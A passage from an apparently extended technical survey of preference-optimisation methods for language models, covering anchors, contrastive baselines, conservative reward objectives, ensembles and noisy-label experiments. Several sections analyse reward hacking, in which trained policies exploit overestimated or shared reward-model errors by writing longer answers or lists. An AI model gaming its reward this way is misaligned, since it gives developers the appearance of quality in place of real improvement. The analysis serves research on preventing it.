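| Source of the preferred response | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| The better of two Llama responses | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
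| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of a Llama response | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| A new response by GPT-4 Turbo | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

The first and third rows fit the theory, and in the third the wrong direction lowers the score by 8 points. The second row is less clear, because APO-zero had the best single checkpoint but APO-down did better on average. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count it in favour of APO-zero. In the last row the preferred responses came from a much stronger model, and APO-zero still made Llama worse. The researchers attribute this to the pairs differing in many ways unrelated to quality. An anchor gives the model no information about which of those differences matter.

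### Subtracting a baseline during reinforcement learning

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, put the baseline into the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model from the earlier fine-tuning stage writes k responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The policy's reward is then

r(x, y) − b(x),

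where b(x) is the average of the k scores. If ordinary responses to an easy prompt score 6 and those to a hard one score 1, a response that scores 3 now counts as poor on the easy prompt and good on the hard one.

Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward doesn't change which policy is best. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the subtraction multiplies π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) by exp(−b(x)/β). That factor is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we divide by Z(x) to make the probabilities add up to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues state the general result from the DPO paper that two rewards have the same optimal policy if their difference depends only on the prompt.

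Shen and colleagues argue that contrastive rewards penalise uncertainty. In their analysis, a response is either good or bad, and the reward model scores a bad response 1 with probability c₀ and a good response 0 with probability c₁. A response with probability p of being good then has an expected score of c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. If a baseline response has probability p_b of being good, subtracting its expected score leaves (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − p_b). The factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, but the ordinary reward already contains that factor, and the subtraction removes only the constant c₀.

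A baseline can still make training steadier, because each update depends less on whether the reward model tends to give high or low scores to responses to that prompt. In a test where people judged the comparisons on which GPT-4 was inconsistent or declared a tie, the method beat PPO on every task. With one baseline response, it won more often than it lost by 2.9 percentage points on helpful dialogue and 3.0 on summaries. With five, the leads were 18.5 and 28.0 points. Each task had only about 100 prompts, so these leads have margins of error of up to about 18 points.

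Some of the gain may come from rescaling the reward. After subtracting the baseline, Shen and colleagues multiply the result by the ratio of the original reward's running average to the contrastive reward's. If those averages are 4 and 0.5, reward differences become eight times as large. Unless the KL penalty is scaled up too, this has the same effect as dividing its coefficient β by 8.

### UAPO's learned anchor

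Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, make the anchor something the model learns for each prompt. The method is called UAPO. A small linear layer reads the model's internal representation of each prompt token and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying these numbers gives u(x), and the anchor is

r_⊥ = β log[u_policy(x)/u_ref(x)] + γ,

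where γ is a constant that the developer chooses. The loss scores each response against this anchor:

UAPO loss = −log σ(r_w − r_⊥) − log σ(r_⊥ − r_l).

Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and response B has a reward of 2. The table shows how strongly one label pushes each reward up or down under DPO and under the split loss with the anchor in three positions.

| Loss | Label favours A: push on A / B | Label favours B: push on A / B |
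|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.27 / −0.27 | −0.73 / +0.73 |
| Split, anchor at 0 | +0.05 / −0.88 | −0.95 / +0.12 |
| Split, anchor at 2.5 | +0.38 / −0.38 | −0.62 / +0.62 |
| Split, anchor at 5 | +0.88 / −0.05 | −0.12 / +0.95 |

When both responses lie above the anchor, a correct label barely raises A and pushes B down more than three times as hard as DPO does. If annotators follow Bradley–Terry and choose A 73% of the time, DPO's pushes cancel on average, leaving the rewards unchanged. With the anchor at 0, the average push is downward, 0.22 on A and 0.61 on B, so ordinary disagreement over two good answers makes both less likely. If the anchor is above both responses, the same disagreement makes both more likely, even if they are bad.

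However, the anchor also moves during training. In the row with the anchor at 0, a label for A also pushes the anchor up by 0.83. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the anchor is halfway between the two rewards, where the loss is −2 log σ(d/2). This minimum depends only on the margin d, so an anchor that adapted perfectly to every pair would bring back the ambiguity it was meant to remove. UAPO's anchor depends on the prompt through one linear layer, so it probably adapts only partly.

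### An upper bound presented as an equality

Wang and colleagues derive the split loss from the Bradley–Terry model. They correctly show that

log σ(r_w − r_⊥) + log σ(r_⊥ − r_l) ≤ log σ(r_w − r_l),

but in the next step they write the left-hand side as the log-probability of the preference, as if the two sides were equal. The split loss is really an upper bound on the DPO loss. For A preferred to B with the anchor at 0, it is 2.18, compared with 0.31 for DPO. Moving the anchor to the midpoint lowers it to 0.95, which is as close as it gets.

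The left-hand side is instead the log-probability that the preferred response clears the bar and the other fails, assuming the two outcomes are independent. In the example, the probability is 11% that only A clears the bar and 4% that only B does. Most of the remaining 84% is the case where both clear it, which the loss treats as impossible. If exactly one response clears the bar, the probability that it is A is 73%, which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

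Minimising an upper bound on a loss can give a different solution from minimising the loss itself. If a share q of many labels favours A, the split loss puts A above the anchor by log[q/(1 − q)] and B below it by the same amount. The margin is therefore twice the one DPO learns, wherever the anchor is. For the earlier pair with a 90% preference and 20% flips, the margin would be 2.09, close to the true 2.20, but without flips it would be 4.39. Halving β in DPO has the same effect, so the doubling isn't a correction for noise.

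Splitting the comparison also discards information about what each response was compared with. A response that beats a terrible answer 95% of the time ends up far above the anchor, while one that beats an excellent answer 40% of the time ends up below it. Bradley–Terry can account for the quality of the competing answer if other comparisons connect the responses.

### An uncertainty term that cancels

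Wang and colleagues also present the anchor as a penalty for uncertainty, similar to the lower confidence bounds used in cautious reinforcement learning. They subtract a term û(x) from the reward and derive the best policy. Since û(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels for the same reason as the contrastive baseline, and their appendix writes the DPO loss with −û(x) + û(x) inside it. The term can't make the policy prefer a safe answer to a risky one, because it takes the same amount from both. The loss also trains the anchor only to fall between preferred and rejected responses, not to measure uncertainty.

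After the split, the anchor no longer cancels, so it can affect training through the gradients. Its position determines how much an update raises the preferred response and lowers the other. Updates to the anchor also change the policy, since the two share an internal representation of the prompt.

The constant γ has a large influence at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. Both responses then have a reward of 0, so the anchor is exactly γ. The push on the preferred response is e^γ times the push on the other, which is 2.7 times at γ = 1 and 90 times at γ = 4.5, two of the values the researchers tried. At the higher value, UAPO begins almost as ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which may be useful but is unrelated to estimating uncertainty.

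### More rejected responses per prompt

Because the split loss has a separate part for each response, it extends to uneven numbers of good and bad ones. With one preferred response and several rejected ones, the second part becomes

−log[exp(r_⊥) / (exp(r_⊥) + sum of exp(r_l) over the rejected responses)].

If the anchor is 1 and three rejected responses have rewards of 0, −1 and −2, the downward pushes on them are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The rejected response with the highest reward is pushed down the most, even if it was nearly as good as the preferred one.

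Wang and colleagues tested UAPO and SimUAPO, which adds an anchor to SimPO. For each prompt, a model wrote five responses, and the one a reward model scored highest became the preferred response. The table gives the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate followed by the Arena-Hard win rate, both in per cent.

| Model and data | DPO | UAPO | SimPO | SimUAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, pairs | 20.5 / 13.4 | 23.1 / 11.1 | 29.0 / 19.9 | 28.6 / 17.7 |
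| Llama-3-8B, pairs | 41.2 / 33.9 | 41.2 / 32.1 | 50.1 / 27.7 | 51.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, pairs | 68.8 / 58.4 | 70.2 / 58.8 | 72.6 / 57.8 | 73.5 / 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B, three rejected responses | 17.0 / 8.4 | 24.1 / 13.8 | 14.5 / 9.2 | 21.9 / 23.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, three rejected responses | 43.3 / 30.1 | 44.0 / 33.5 | 45.7 / 27.5 | 55.2 / 35.2 |

On ordinary pairs, adding the anchor improved 7 of the 12 results, lowered 4 and left one unchanged. With three rejected responses, it improved all eight results, partly because the extra responses made SimPO worse on both models and DPO worse on Mistral. This is the best evidence for UAPO. But every prompt in this data had both a preferred and a rejected response, so the experiment doesn't test training on unpaired responses.

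The learned part of the anchor doesn't replace tuning. Without γ, UAPO's AlpacaEval score on Gemma fell from 70.2% to 55.4%, below DPO's 68.8%. On Mistral, removing γ lowered the AlpacaEval score but raised the Arena-Hard score from 11.1% to 14.9%.

An anchor should help when a prompt has several acceptable answers, and one category of the RewardBench 2 test covers such prompts. In that category, Gemma scored 36.1 with UAPO and 20.7 with DPO, while Llama scored 29.9 with SimUAPO and 22.1 with SimPO. The anchor made almost no difference for Gemma with SimUAPO or Llama with UAPO.

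### One experiment with flipped labels

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues injected label noise by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 40% of the training pairs, although they describe this as a shift between training and evaluation preferences. They compared SimPO with SimUAPO on AlpacaEval 2. The figures in brackets are relative changes from training on the original labels.

| Measure | SimPO | SimUAPO |
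|---|---|---|
| Mistral, length-adjusted | 26.4% (−9.0%) | 28.0% (−2.1%) |
| Mistral, unadjusted | 27.2% (−14.7%) | 30.9% (−4.0%) |
| Llama, length-adjusted | 46.9% (−6.4%) | 48.7% (−4.9%) |
| Llama, unadjusted | 43.9% (−2.9%) | 41.8% (−12.2%) |

SimUAPO lost less on three measures and four times as much on the fourth. The experiment used a single flip rate and didn't test UAPO, DPO or any correction designed for flipped labels. Flipping 40% of labels removes four fifths of the signal, yet SimPO's length-adjusted score with Llama fell only from 50.1% to 46.9%. The model had scored 26.0% before preference training. Much of what this benchmark measures may therefore not depend on getting most individual labels right.

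The original labels came from a reward model, so they contain no errors from inattention and no disagreement between people. The experiments therefore can't show that the anchor handles the inconsistent human judgements that motivated it.

### When an anchor helps with noise

An anchor is necessary when users rate single responses, for example with a thumbs-up, because there is no second response to compare. For comparisons, an anchor helps most when it adds information that isn't in the labels. A developer who knows that the preferred responses are worse than the model's own can choose APO-down so that the model doesn't learn to imitate them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using an existing reward model to make that choice for each pair, though the reward model's errors would then affect the choice.

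An anchor learned from the same comparisons adds less. Its best position for a pair is the midpoint between the two responses, whichever one the label favours, so random label flips don't move it and it can't be used to identify which labels are flipped. Errors in its position matter most when the two responses are similar in quality, because the anchor's position then almost entirely determines whether training pushes one response up or the other down.

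Even a well-placed anchor protects against flipped labels only if the loss uses it to give less weight to labels that look wrong. Suppose the response labelled better is 2 below the anchor and the other is 2 above it, so the label looks wrong for both. KTO gives each response a gradient weight of 0.10, less than half its maximum of 0.25, whereas UAPO gives each a weight of 0.88, close to its maximum of 1.

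## How do conservative objectives guard against an uncertain reward?

A reward model's scores are less reliable for some responses than for others, and training pushes the policy towards the responses whose rewards it overestimates. A conservative objective lowers the estimated reward where the estimate is uncertain, so a high score counts for less when little evidence supports it. The reduction has to differ between responses to the same prompt. UAPO's anchor is also presented as a penalty for uncertainty, but it subtracts the same amount from every response, so it cancels out.

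### Why a policy finds the overestimates

Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the model will overestimate the highest-scoring response by 0.88. With 1,000 responses, the average overestimate rises to 1.62. Reinforcement learning searches even more widely. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy's average overestimate is the error variance divided by β, which is 2.5 when β is 0.1. This formula assumes there are enough different responses for errors that large to occur.

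Noisy labels make these errors larger. For close pairs, randomly flipping 25% of the labels halves the signal. After correction for this shrinkage, the errors are about twice as large as they would be without the flips, given the same number of comparisons. The highest-scoring of 16 responses is then 1.77 worse than its score.

The damage is greatest for responses that annotators rarely compared. Suppose 1,000 poor responses each appear in one comparison, against a response whose true reward is 1 higher. Under Bradley–Terry, about 270 of them will win by chance, or about 360 if 20% of the labels are flipped, and a few such wins are enough for the policy to go wrong.

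*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor but rarely compared response wins by chance, and training favors it. In one example with three possible responses, more than half the data covers the best one, yet DPO, IPO and SimPO have at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. In Type II, a good but rarely compared response loses by chance, and training makes a good starting model worse. Both types can happen while the policy stays close to the reference model, so the usual KL penalty doesn't prevent them.

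### The lower confidence bound

The simplest conservative score is a lower confidence bound,

mean reward − k · standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures uncertainty about the reward and k sets the degree of caution. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true reward falls below the bound 16% of the time for k = 1 and 2.3% of the time for k = 2.

Write m(y) for the estimated reward of response y, s(y) for its standard deviation and r(y) for its true reward. Suppose every estimate is within k·s(y) of the truth. Let y* be the best response and ŷ the one with the highest lower bound. Then

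r(ŷ) ≥ m(ŷ) − k·s(ŷ) ≥ m(y*) − k·s(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2k·s(y*).

The first and last steps use the assumption about the errors, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest bound. The loss from choosing ŷ is therefore at most 2k·s(y*), which depends only on how well the data covers the best response. If we instead chose the response with the highest mean, the loss could also include that response's uncertainty, which can be very large for an unusual response.

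Suppose four reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0, and response B scores of 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 0.9. The standard deviations are 0.16 and 1.00.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 1.84 | 1.40 |
| Lowest score | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| Mean − variance/(2β), β = 0.1 | 1.87 | −2.63 |
| −β log[average of exp(−score/β)], β = 0.1 | 1.91 | 1.04 |

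B has the higher mean, but A ranks higher under every conservative rule. With the lower confidence bound, the choice switches from B to A once k exceeds about 0.48.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the last rule by letting an opponent replace the distribution of possible rewards with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence between them. The result approaches the mean reward as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, the result equals the mean minus variance/(2β).

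The policy multiplies a response's probability by exp(score/β), so a random error with variance s² inflates this factor by exp(s²/(2β²)) on average. Subtracting the penalty s²/(2β) from the score cancels this inflation exactly.

For small ensembles, the paper recommends the bell-curve formula as a default, although it estimates that a variance computed from five models has a relative error of about 71%. The formula can also produce scores that are far too low. In the table, it gives B a score of −2.63, even though no model scored B below 0.9.

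### Uncertainty relative to a reference response

Comparisons only measure differences in reward, so each reward model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants carry no information about quality, but they can make the penalties meaningless by deciding which response wins. Suppose one model puts A ahead of B by 1, another puts B ahead by 3, and each response gets the lower of its two scores. If one model's scores are all about 10 points lower than the other's, both responses get their scores from that model, so A wins if it is the first model and B wins if it is the second.

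*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Another solution is to subtract a reference response's score from every response's score within each model, so that adding a constant to any model's scores no longer changes the result. With A as the reference in the four-model example, B's advantages are 1.0, 0.7, 1.0 and −1.1. Their mean is 0.40 and their standard deviation is 1.01, so with k = 1 B's lower bound is −0.61. A's advantage over itself is 0, so A wins again.

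*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same principle to an ensemble of DPO-type policies. It adjusts each policy's implied reward by subtracting that policy's average implied reward over responses to the same prompt in the data the policy didn't train on. It then takes the lowest adjusted value across the ensemble.

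### Pessimistic estimation from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed how to calculate such a bound without an ensemble. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The usual Bradley–Terry fit gives estimated weights and a region around them that contains the true weights with high probability. The method scores each policy by its lowest value over the weights in that region and picks the policy with the highest score.

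The lowest value has an exact form. Let f be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a reference vector, and let Σ be the average of (feature difference)(feature difference)ᵀ over the compared pairs. Leaving out a small regularising term, the method subtracts

C · √[(dim + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)] · √(fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f)

from the estimated reward, where n is the number of comparisons, dim is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance of failure, γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve and C is a constant. The last factor is large when the policy relies on features that rarely differed between compared responses. For example, if 10,000 pairs differ in politeness and 25 differ by the same amount in their use of citations, and the two vary independently, a policy that relies on citations gets a penalty 20 times as large as one that relies equally on politeness.

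The reference vector is necessary for the same reason as the reference response. In Zhu and colleagues' example, one response has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so comparisons can't reveal its weight, and the uncertainty about either response's total reward is unbounded. But the data does reveal the reward of the difference between the responses, (0, 1). Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. The reference gets no penalty, so the policy departs from it only when the estimated gain exceeds the uncertainty.

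With high probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times the best policy's penalty. In one constructed problem with four possible responses, choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic method's loss shrinks as 1/√n. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to annotators who differ and uses a lower bound on the reward to choose the best of several responses, also with a loss that shrinks as 1/√n.

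These results assume that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a confident tone makes annotators favour false answers, collecting more comparisons shrinks the uncertainty penalty even though the estimated reward is still wrong.

### Four ways to estimate the uncertainty

A full neural network has no fixed features, so developers can't apply Zhu and colleagues' formula directly. The most common substitute is an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random seeds or training data. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single model. Sharing most of the network among the models reduces the compute needed. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters (small add-on modules) prevented reward hacking better than ensembles that varied only the last layer.

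WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the weights of several reward models into one network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single model. If the models were linear, averaging their weights would be the same as averaging their scores, so WARM resembles the mean rule in the table. But the averaged network gives only one score, so there are no separate scores from which to calculate a penalty.

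Bayesian last-layer methods keep the network's internal representation fixed and estimate a bell-curve distribution over the weights of the final layer. The variance of a response's reward then has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' penalty, with the representation as the features. For a representation with 4,096 numbers, the extra calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running an 8-billion-parameter model. However, if the representation maps a good answer and a subtly wrong one to nearly the same point, the method will assign both nearly the same variance.

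Other reward models output a mean and a variance for each response, as in distributional preference learning. A related method (Dorka, 2024) predicts several quantiles of the reward distribution and trains the policy on the lower ones. These models need only one pass through one network, but they may measure a different kind of uncertainty.

### Missing data and human disagreement

Suppose 10,000 people rate an opinionated answer and a bland one. The opinionated answer averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the bland one averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard errors of the averages are only 0.015 and 0.002, so a penalty for having too little data barely changes either score, and the opinionated answer wins. A penalty for disagreement that subtracts one standard deviation (k = 1) lowers the opinionated answer to 0.5 and the bland one to 0.8, so the bland answer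 wins.

Penalising disagreement can be right when a response would seriously harm a minority of users. But this is a value judgement, and it makes the policy avoid anything that divides people, however much data the developer collects. A penalty for missing data, by contrast, should disappear as comparisons accumulate.

A variance learned from disagreement may also fail to indicate where data is missing, because for a response unlike anything in training, the predicted variance is an extrapolation, just like the predicted mean. The loss can distort the variance too. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that binary labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference identically, and recommends training on annotators' stated confidence with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

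### Early tests of ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the lowest score and a variance penalty as ways to combine an ensemble's scores. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as the true ones and trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its labels for 46,000 prompts. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to imitate the disagreement among real annotators.

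The ensembles were first used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the final true reward was higher for ensembles than for a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule led to over-optimisation, which the two conservative rules avoided.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final reward considerably.

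All five models in each ensemble trained on the same wrong labels and differed only in the last layer's starting values and the order of the data. Their disagreement therefore reflected randomness in training more than uncertainty about which labels were wrong, but it still helped with random errors.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and more varied ensembles. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, and repeated this at three sizes. The 25 models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

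Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained differently worked best. On summaries, the outputs chosen by the largest models beat the starting policy's output 90.0% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% with a single model. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked as well as any other way of combining them. Taking the lowest score generally did worse, so most of the benefit came from averaging.

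The policy still learned to exploit errors that all five reward models shared. When trained for helpfulness, it wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The penalty can't stop these changes because all five models score them as improvements.

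When models share errors, the spread between them can understate how wrong the ensemble is. Suppose each of five models has an error with standard deviation s, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The ensemble's average then has an error of 0.92s, but the expected spread between models is only about 0.45s. Adding more models can't bring the error below 0.89s. At a correlation of 1, the models agree perfectly and the penalty is zero, but the error is still s.

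*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites similar evidence from Gleave and Irving in 2022. They found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, and suggested this was partly because all the members came from the same pretrained model.

### A Bayesian reward model under flipped labels

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the network calculates the reward. Their model, BNRM, describes each response by a list of non-negative factors θ and multiplies them by shared weights Φ:

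reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

The distribution of θ represents ambiguity in individual responses and judgements, and the distribution of Φ represents uncertainty about which factors matter. Training also penalises departures from a prior that favours values near zero, so a factor such as length should get a substantial weight only if the comparisons strongly support it. This is also a form of caution, but it shrinks weights instead of subtracting a standard deviation.

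The table gives accuracy in per cent for 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons without added flips. InfoRM limits how much information about a response reaches the reward.

| Reward model | Held-out data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 61.1 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
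| InfoRM | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.4 | 71.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM beat the ensemble on all four tests. InfoRM was slightly ahead of BNRM on HHH Alignment and slightly behind it on RewardBench. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that, if the reward is linear, adding a penalty based on InfoRM's approach is equivalent to optimising the worst-case reward in a confidence region.

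Duan and colleagues then added label noise at rates from 10% to 40%. At 40%, BNRM improved on plain Bradley–Terry by up to 16.7%, and did about as well as Bradley–Terry did at 10% to 20%. They compared it only with plain Bradley–Terry, so the test doesn't show whether an ensemble or a flip-rate correction would have done as well. BNRM was already 8 points ahead on RewardBench without added noise, so much of its advantage probably comes from better generalisation. The correlation between length and reward also fell from 0.49 to 0.12 on a test where the worse responses were longer, which suggests the same.

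The evidence from trained policies is less clear. Duan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of BNRM to train two Llama models, and 10 of the 16 benchmark scores rose while 6 fell. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's answer 51% of the time and the original model's 31% of the time, with the rest ties. The original model had not had this training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of BNRM from that of reinforcement learning in general.

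### χPO changes the price of moving

A policy trained directly on comparisons has no separate reward to reduce, so its loss has to be conservative instead. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty that grows with the ratio itself.

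The reason lies in how reward errors carry over from one policy to another. Suppose a reward model learned from responses written by the reference model, and let e be its typical (root-mean-square) error on them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on a new policy's responses is at most

e · √C, where C = average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's responses.

C is a coverage coefficient, which equals 1 when the policy matches the reference model and grows when the policy favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. Suppose the policy gives 1% probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts. That adds only 0.09 to the KL divergence, but it adds 100 to C, so the possible error grows about tenfold.

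χPO replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's margin with

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and clips very large margins. With β = 0.1, DPO makes a response 22,000 times as likely as before to give it an implied reward 1 higher than that of a response whose probability hasn't changed. In χPO, making it 8.8 times as likely is enough. The policy can fit the same labels while moving much less.

For n comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most about

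V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, R is the largest possible reward, V limits the implied reward differences, |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and δ is the chance of failure. This guarantee depends only on the coverage of a good comparison policy, whereas DPO's depends on the worst coverage among all the policies it could choose. But the best β depends on unknown quantities, and e^(2R) grows from 7 to 22,000 as R rises from 1 to 5.

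The proof also requires the reference model to have written both responses in every pair. Rashidinejad and Tian show that χPO can suffer from Type I reward hacking when the pairs come from elsewhere. A response may then be common under the reference model but rare in the data, so staying close to the reference model doesn't keep the policy close to responses that the data covers well. Many public datasets contain responses from other models.

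### Reward distillation and POWER-DL

Reward-model distillation (Fisch et al., *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, 2024) trains the policy so that its implied reward differences match those of a separate reward model. In the pessimistic version, the developer supplies a set of plausible reward models, and the policy maximises its reward under the worst of them. This adds one KL term to the distillation loss. A variant without a separate reward model uses the set of implied rewards that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. That set includes finite rewards even for pairs on which DPO would widen the margin without limit.

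Huang and colleagues group this work with methods that add a fine-tuning term to DPO. They point out that existing guarantees for such methods assume a convex set of policies, in which any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Language models don't satisfy this condition, and the guarantees can fail without it.

POWER, from Rashidinejad and Tian, also trains the policy against unfavourable rewards, but it replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy term, which rewards varied output and weights responses differently. Because POWER doesn't hold the policy to the reference model, the policy can learn from responses that the data covers well but the reference model rarely produces. Its guarantee compares the policy with the best policy that the data covers, and holds even when the preference pairs come from other models.

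This addresses only Type I reward hacking, so POWER-DL adds dynamic labels for Type II. For a soft label q, the push on A's margin over B is q − σ(d). The method gradually moves each label towards the value at which this push is zero. If a good response has lost its only comparison and the margin is still near zero, the push fades as the label moves from 0 towards 0.5, and the policy stays near its starting point. Responses that are compared often move the policy further before their labels have changed much. Unlike the methods in the earlier section on correcting labels, which discount labels that contradict the policy, this one is designed to discount labels with little data behind them.

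Across several settings, Rashidinejad and Tian report gains over DPO of up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard. These gains don't show that the method neutralised chance labels in particular.

| Method | What the comparisons must cover | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimation | Feature differences between a good policy's responses and the reference | Linear reward with known features |
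| χPO | A good policy's responses, in pairs written by the reference model | Policy class contains the regularised optimum; bounded rewards |
| Reward distillation | A good policy's responses | Convex policy class |
| POWER | A good policy's responses, in pairs from any source | Bradley–Terry labels generated by the true reward |

The first three guarantees also rely on Bradley–Terry labels.

### The price of caution

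In the four-model example, B's estimated advantage over A was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 1.01. If the advantage is normally distributed, B has a 65% probability of being better, and someone choosing between these two responses once should take B. Caution makes sense for a policy because it searches through a huge number of responses, and the search favours those with overestimated rewards. But when a high-scoring response really is better, applying the penalty means losing the improvement. For example, if the fourth model was wrong and B's true reward is 2.9, choosing A reduces the reward by 0.9.

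These losses occur mostly on prompts with few comparisons, such as those in less common languages or specialist subjects, and on answers better than anything in the data. In these cases the policy stays near its starting model, which is safe if that model was good but otherwise misses possible improvements. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the lowest score can reduce performance for this reason.

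New labels could recover some of the loss. Zhu and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare the pairs whose feature difference the existing data covers least. This requires a good measure of uncertainty, which ensembles may not provide. When Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, the resulting reward models were no better than those trained on randomly chosen pairs.

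## Do methods tested on artificial flips work with real annotators?

Most of the evidence for noise-robust training comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers take a public set of comparisons, reverse a fixed share of the labels at random, train a policy with each method and have another model judge which policy writes better answers. *Learning Where It Matters*, for example, flipped 20% of the model-generated labels in UltraFeedback and then trained a Mistral model on the data. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), a language model compares two replies to an Anthropic dialogue and picks the more helpful and harmless one. The policy's score is 1 + (wins − losses)/comparisons, so a score of 1 means it won as often as it lost.

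Sometimes a reward model also supplies the original preferences, as in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). Kim and colleagues used the same reward model for the true preferences and the final score. This gives an advantage to methods that recover the unflipped labels, because the labels and the score come from the same model.

Model labels often differ from human ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports 68% agreement between a model judge and 155,577 human choices from Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. People agree with each other about as often, so the mismatch doesn't show that the judge is worse than a person. But a judge's errors can consistently favour one kind of answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges picked personalised answers much more often than the users did. A language model judge predicted only 59.6%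 of the users' clear preferences.

### What random flips leave out

When fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the better response still gets most of the labels on every kind of pair. Annotators who share a bias can favour the worse response on some kinds of pair, so tests with random flips overstate how well a method works if it relies on the majority label or the model's own early predictions. *Learning Where It Matters* also flipped labels by length, which made shorter responses win more often. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO ranked pairs less accurately than plain DPO. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with the same model and dialogues, Dr. DPO had beaten DPO even with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Dr. DPO probably did worse with length-based flips because it gives less weight to labels that contradict the policy, and once the policy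 has learned to favour short answers, many of those labels are correct.

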